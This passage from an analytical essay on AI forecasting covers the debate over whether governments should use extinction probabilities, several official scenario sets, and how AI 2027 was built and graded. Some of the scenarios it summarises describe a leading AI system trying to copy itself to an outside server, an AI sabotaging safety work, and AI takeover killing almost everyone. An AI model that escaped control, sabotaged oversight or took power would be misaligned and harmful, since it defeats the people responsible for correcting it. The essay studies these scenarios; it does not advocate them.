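which is more than their whole estimate in 2022. (The definitions of AGI and extinction differ between the questions, so this is a rough check.) Scores on AI milestones can discredit an estimate that relied on slow progress, but they say little about the other part, how dangerous AGI would be.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting extinction is reasonable as an academic activity, but they object to governments relying on it. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and a probability usually gets its authority from a record of similar cases or a reliable theory. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Extinction from AI has neither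 a record nor a theory of this kind, so in their view its probability is a guess, however carefully the forecaster arrived at it.

They also suspect that the guesses are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters worry about existential risk. Guessing high is also safer under the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster far more for dismissing a real danger than for saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. Small errors have large effects, because a 1% chance of billions of deaths can seem to justify almost any policy, including a halt to AI development. Officials may also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

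Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where good forecasters can build a track record. Even these forecasts need careful definitions. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it gave policymakers very little information.

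Hickman replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting too. They call for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, but Hickman asks by how much. She also argues that a probability is useful because people can see it change. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspaper articles predicted that it would not. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, where the outcome can be checked, but it does not show that changes in a forecast of extinction reflect changes in the actual risk.

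A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a simpler objection. If the probabilities are as unreliable as the essay claims, nobody can be confident that the risk is low either, so policies should hold up whether the risk is high or negligible. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly rejects the idea that governments can give a risk less priority by labeling it "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in advance by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a political position, which no forecasting record could confirm or refute.

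Some analysts need an estimate even when no good one is available. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* asks whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics, which it could not answer without some estimate of that danger. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for this, while warning that they are not necessarily correct and that the two groups disagree substantially. Published forecasts from people who explained their reasons are easier to criticise than a number the analyst made up.

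How much the gap matters depends on the decision. Both groups in the 2022 tournament treated AI as a priority for extra money and researchers. A government could use either estimate, 0.38% or 3%, to decide whether to fund more safety research. To decide whether to stop AI development, it might need to know which estimate was closer to the truth, and it can't learn that from either group's record.

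## What have scenarios added to thinking about transformative AI?

Scores can show who expected AI to improve quickly, but they don't show what companies and governments would do as it improved. Foresight teams have written sets of scenarios about those responses, without assigning probabilities. A few people with strong records in scored forecasting have instead written a single story with dates.

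### Sets without odds

Britain's Government Office for Science made its first AI scenarios in a hurry, to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office admits in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* that it may have missed some evidence and that it deliberately left out largely benign futures. It added *Augmented Growth* to the 2026 set partly to restore the balance.

The 2026 set also covers very fast progress. In *Take-Off*, AI overtakes experts from 2029 because automation has sped up AI research. A leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the race with China is so tense that nobody acts on it. Even in *Slow Burn*, the slowest scenario, the Government Office for Science assumes substantially better AI than today's, with progress slowing only after 2028. All five futures assume that the UK government does nothing new, so that officials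 can test their own policies against them.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives four scenarios as a baseline for studying AI's effects. The scenarios draw on experts' views and the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. According to the OECD web page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which also summarises the paper, they range from stalled to accelerated progress, and the work contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

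The widest range of scenarios comes from *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. Its five scenarios run from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. CFG chose them to be thought-provoking as well as plausible. It lists Shell's 2025 energy scenarios and the IPCC's climate pathways among the examples it followed.

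In Canada, the think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in spring 2025 with people from government, universities and business. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because of their "increasing plausibility" and possibly short timelines. It makes this judgement of probability without giving a number.

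The Millennium Project, an international futures research group, used the Delphi method to study AGI. In the first phase, 55 AGI leaders from countries including the United States and China answered 22 questions. The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (August 2023) warned that advanced AI could arrive sooner than expected. For the second phase, The Millennium Project (2024) defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems. Participants in a "Real-Time Delphi" then had weeks to revise their answers as they read each other's arguments. According to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), 335 people from 65 countries took part, and the exercise produced 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of international governance. A third phase produced five scenarios.

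The study led a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Jerome Glenn, who heads The Millennium Project, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI, as the project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes. The panel, whose members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, produced a report, so the documented result of the study is further advice.

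Foresight teams did consider very fast progress. But a set of scenarios ranging from an AI winter to an intelligence explosion will contain something like whatever happens, so no outcome can count against the set.

### A story with dates

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published an online essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He imagined 2022 in detail, then imagined 2023 as if his account of 2022 were true, and continued year by year to 2026. He later joined the AI company OpenAI, where he wrote internal reports on how the race to AGI might unfold. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that he left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He then founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, his co-author on the sequel, was first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND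 Forecasting Initiative.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) credits the 2021 essay with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, models that reason step by step, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. It also says the essay got many things wrong. One was AI propaganda, which the team admits "hasn't been as effective as feared" (quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts). A list of successes chosen by the writer's own team can't show how often such scenarios are right.

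Lifland drafted the first version of the sequel in early 2024. The team wrote the story up to mid-2025, continued one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which players act out the decisions of the main parties, much like RAND's political games of the 1950s. More than 100 people commented on drafts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging.

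Numerical forecasts played a smaller part in AI 2027 than a reader might guess. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland explains that the team made its estimates of computing power early and used them directly in the story. For the goals of the AI systems, it listed several hypotheses and used the one it found most likely. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement. The models of when AI would automate coding, and how quickly superintelligence would follow, came late, when moving the story back a year would have taken a great deal of rewriting. They affected the spacing of some milestones, but the team mostly used them to explain reasoning it had already done.

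In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up AI research, and China steals one of its models in early 2027. By autumn, OpenBrain's researchers have circumstantial evidence that their newest system is sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo about it. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, and people narrowly keep control.

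### How likely was it meant to be?

The website describes the aim as "predictive accuracy", but it gives no probability for the whole story. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They expected AI to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks within 2027, but thought this could happen about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

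Individual details were much less likely. Lifland recalls giving the AI systems' particular goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. In the story, the AI kills all humans. Lifland puts the chance of that below 50% even if a misaligned AI did take over, and many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they published.

Writing down the most likely event at each point doesn't produce the most likely story. Lifland's example is a startling event with a 3% chance each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome leaves it out. But the chance of at least one such event in two years is

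1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events, though critics would have had more to attack.

Delays cause a similar problem. Suppose a story has five consecutive steps, and each has a two-thirds chance of taking three months and a one-third chance of taking a year. A writer who picks the more likely duration for every step gets a total of 15 months, which has only a 13% chance. Exactly one delay, for a total of 24 months, has a 33% chance, and so do exactly two delays, for a total of 33 months. A story written this way therefore tends to finish too early. Taking the date from an overall judgement, as the team did, avoids this problem only if that judgement allows for delays.

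### The authors mark their own work

Most scenarios can't be graded, but *AI 2027* made many numerical predictions that could be. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, overall, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

In the scenario, the takeoff runs from roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 to match the slower pace gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. By July 2026, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and the same division would put the takeoff between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

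The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. According to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged by category to keep these from dominating. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%.

The AI 2027 team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that coding agents would behave more like employees. But in the scenario, OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months, while the real American companies were within about two months of each other. Some of the successful predictions were easy because they were already true when the team published them.

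In autumn 2025, an outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, reached a more positive verdict. It found that everything the story had scheduled for August had essentially happened by the end of September, and called this "one month behind". Five months of the story had therefore taken about six months, a pace of about 83%.

The baseline for grading the scenario also changed. A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the grade for how much AI speeds up coding was only 17%. A member of the scenario's team replied that the grade was low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping in the first place. Revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the scenario.

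These grades cover the part of the scenario that was easiest to forecast. The team predicted 2025 and 2026 largely by extending existing trends, but the story departs from those trends in 2027, when AI starts to accelerate its own development. The plot also depends on claims about whether AI systems have the right goals, which, as one reader commented on the grading, nobody can yet grade.

### Dates that moved both ways

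Kokotajlo's median forecasts have changed. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a lower bar than AGI because it only has to be better than people at AI research.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, when drafting began | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025, at publication | AGI | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

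Lifland's dates have been later. In the interview he put AGI at about 2035, though he thought this might soon move to 2034.

The November change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8), five months ahead of the story. METR's estimate of the overall speedup could reasonably have been anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation would then put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

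All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Other people have changed their views too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected many such changes of mind, along with the views of a good number of sceptics.

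*My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, had already predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. If METR's estimate is roughly right, the second prediction looks doubtful.

### Precision, vividness and the race

Critics have found real faults in the arithmetic behind the dates. The original timeline model relied on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Suppose that length doubles in six months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings that will ever happen fit into

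6 / 0.10 = 60 months

and the model predicts unlimited task lengths within five years. With a 5% reduction it takes ten years, and with none it never happens. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people strongly disagree about this acceleration and that the predictions vary vastly as a result. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

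FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that co-wrote the timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The main story gives only one date. Lifland says the team corrected its model after criticism from Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, but he rejects titotal's view that such exercises have little value. Lifland has a point, because the critics could not have found these errors in a vaguer story.

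The complaint about vividness is harder to answer. Lifland concedes that the title led people to focus on 2027, and that some readers were annoyed to learn it was not the team's median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings. It had written a second ending, partly to avoid seeming too confident, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the results. The probabilities Tetlock's experts gave for Canada rose to a total of 158%, which suggests that several vivid stories would not necessarily fix the problem. Surveying readers' estimates before and after reading would show how large the problem is.

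Robert Jungk would probably have worried most about the story's race between the United States and China, in which American officials are reluctant to slow down because China is close behind. An American reader might conclude that slowing down is naive, and a Chinese reader might conclude that stealing a model is sensible. Any such effect would be hard to isolate, since both countries had other reasons to compete before 2025. The team answers that it prefers the slowdown ending to the race ending but recommends neither as a plan. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that it is a proposal and not a prediction.

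The story could also influence AI systems, because companies train them on text that includes stories about rebellious AI. *AI 2027* says that science-fiction tropes seem to affect AI behaviour. The AI Futures Project responded to this concern in a July 2025 post, "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy".

The clearest record of official attention is Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, which the AI Futures Project published. It shows that he had access to lawmakers, but not that they changed anything as a result.

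### Questions that nobody had asked

Forecasters in a tournament can predict whether AI will reach a given score by a given date. *AI 2027* describes how one event leads to another, as when the theft of a model narrows the American lead, which makes it harder to act on the safety team's warning. Forecasters could put a probability on each link, but somebody has to think of the links first. According to Epoch AI, the survey behind its review of 2025 forecasts helps to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. Researchers can therefore use scored questions to check parts of such a story.

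In writing the story, the team also ran into a problem with slowing down AI development. For some time it tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but it could not do so without geopolitical assumptions it found unrealistic. The team would not have learned this by estimating a median probability, though the problem may only reflect the limits of what a handful of people could imagine. In *Plan A*, the same group later tried to work out the international rules that a longer delay would need.

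The British scenarios cover matters that *AI 2027* mostly passes over. In *Transformation Economy*, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, income-tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises. A finance ministry could test its budget against that future, but it would find little to use in *AI 2027*, which follows one company and two superpowers. But the office left out new government policy, so the British scenarios can't show how other countries or companies would react to a British decision. Workshop participants have to supply those reactions.

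Neither kind of scenario gives officials the odds they would need to choose between preparations. *AI 2027* presents the race as likelier than the slowdown but gives no probability, so nobody can later score that judgement. Its dates can be checked, however, because the story will have proved too fast if AI has not surpassed humans at every task by January 2028. The British scenarios have no such date, since the office expects the real future to include elements of all five.
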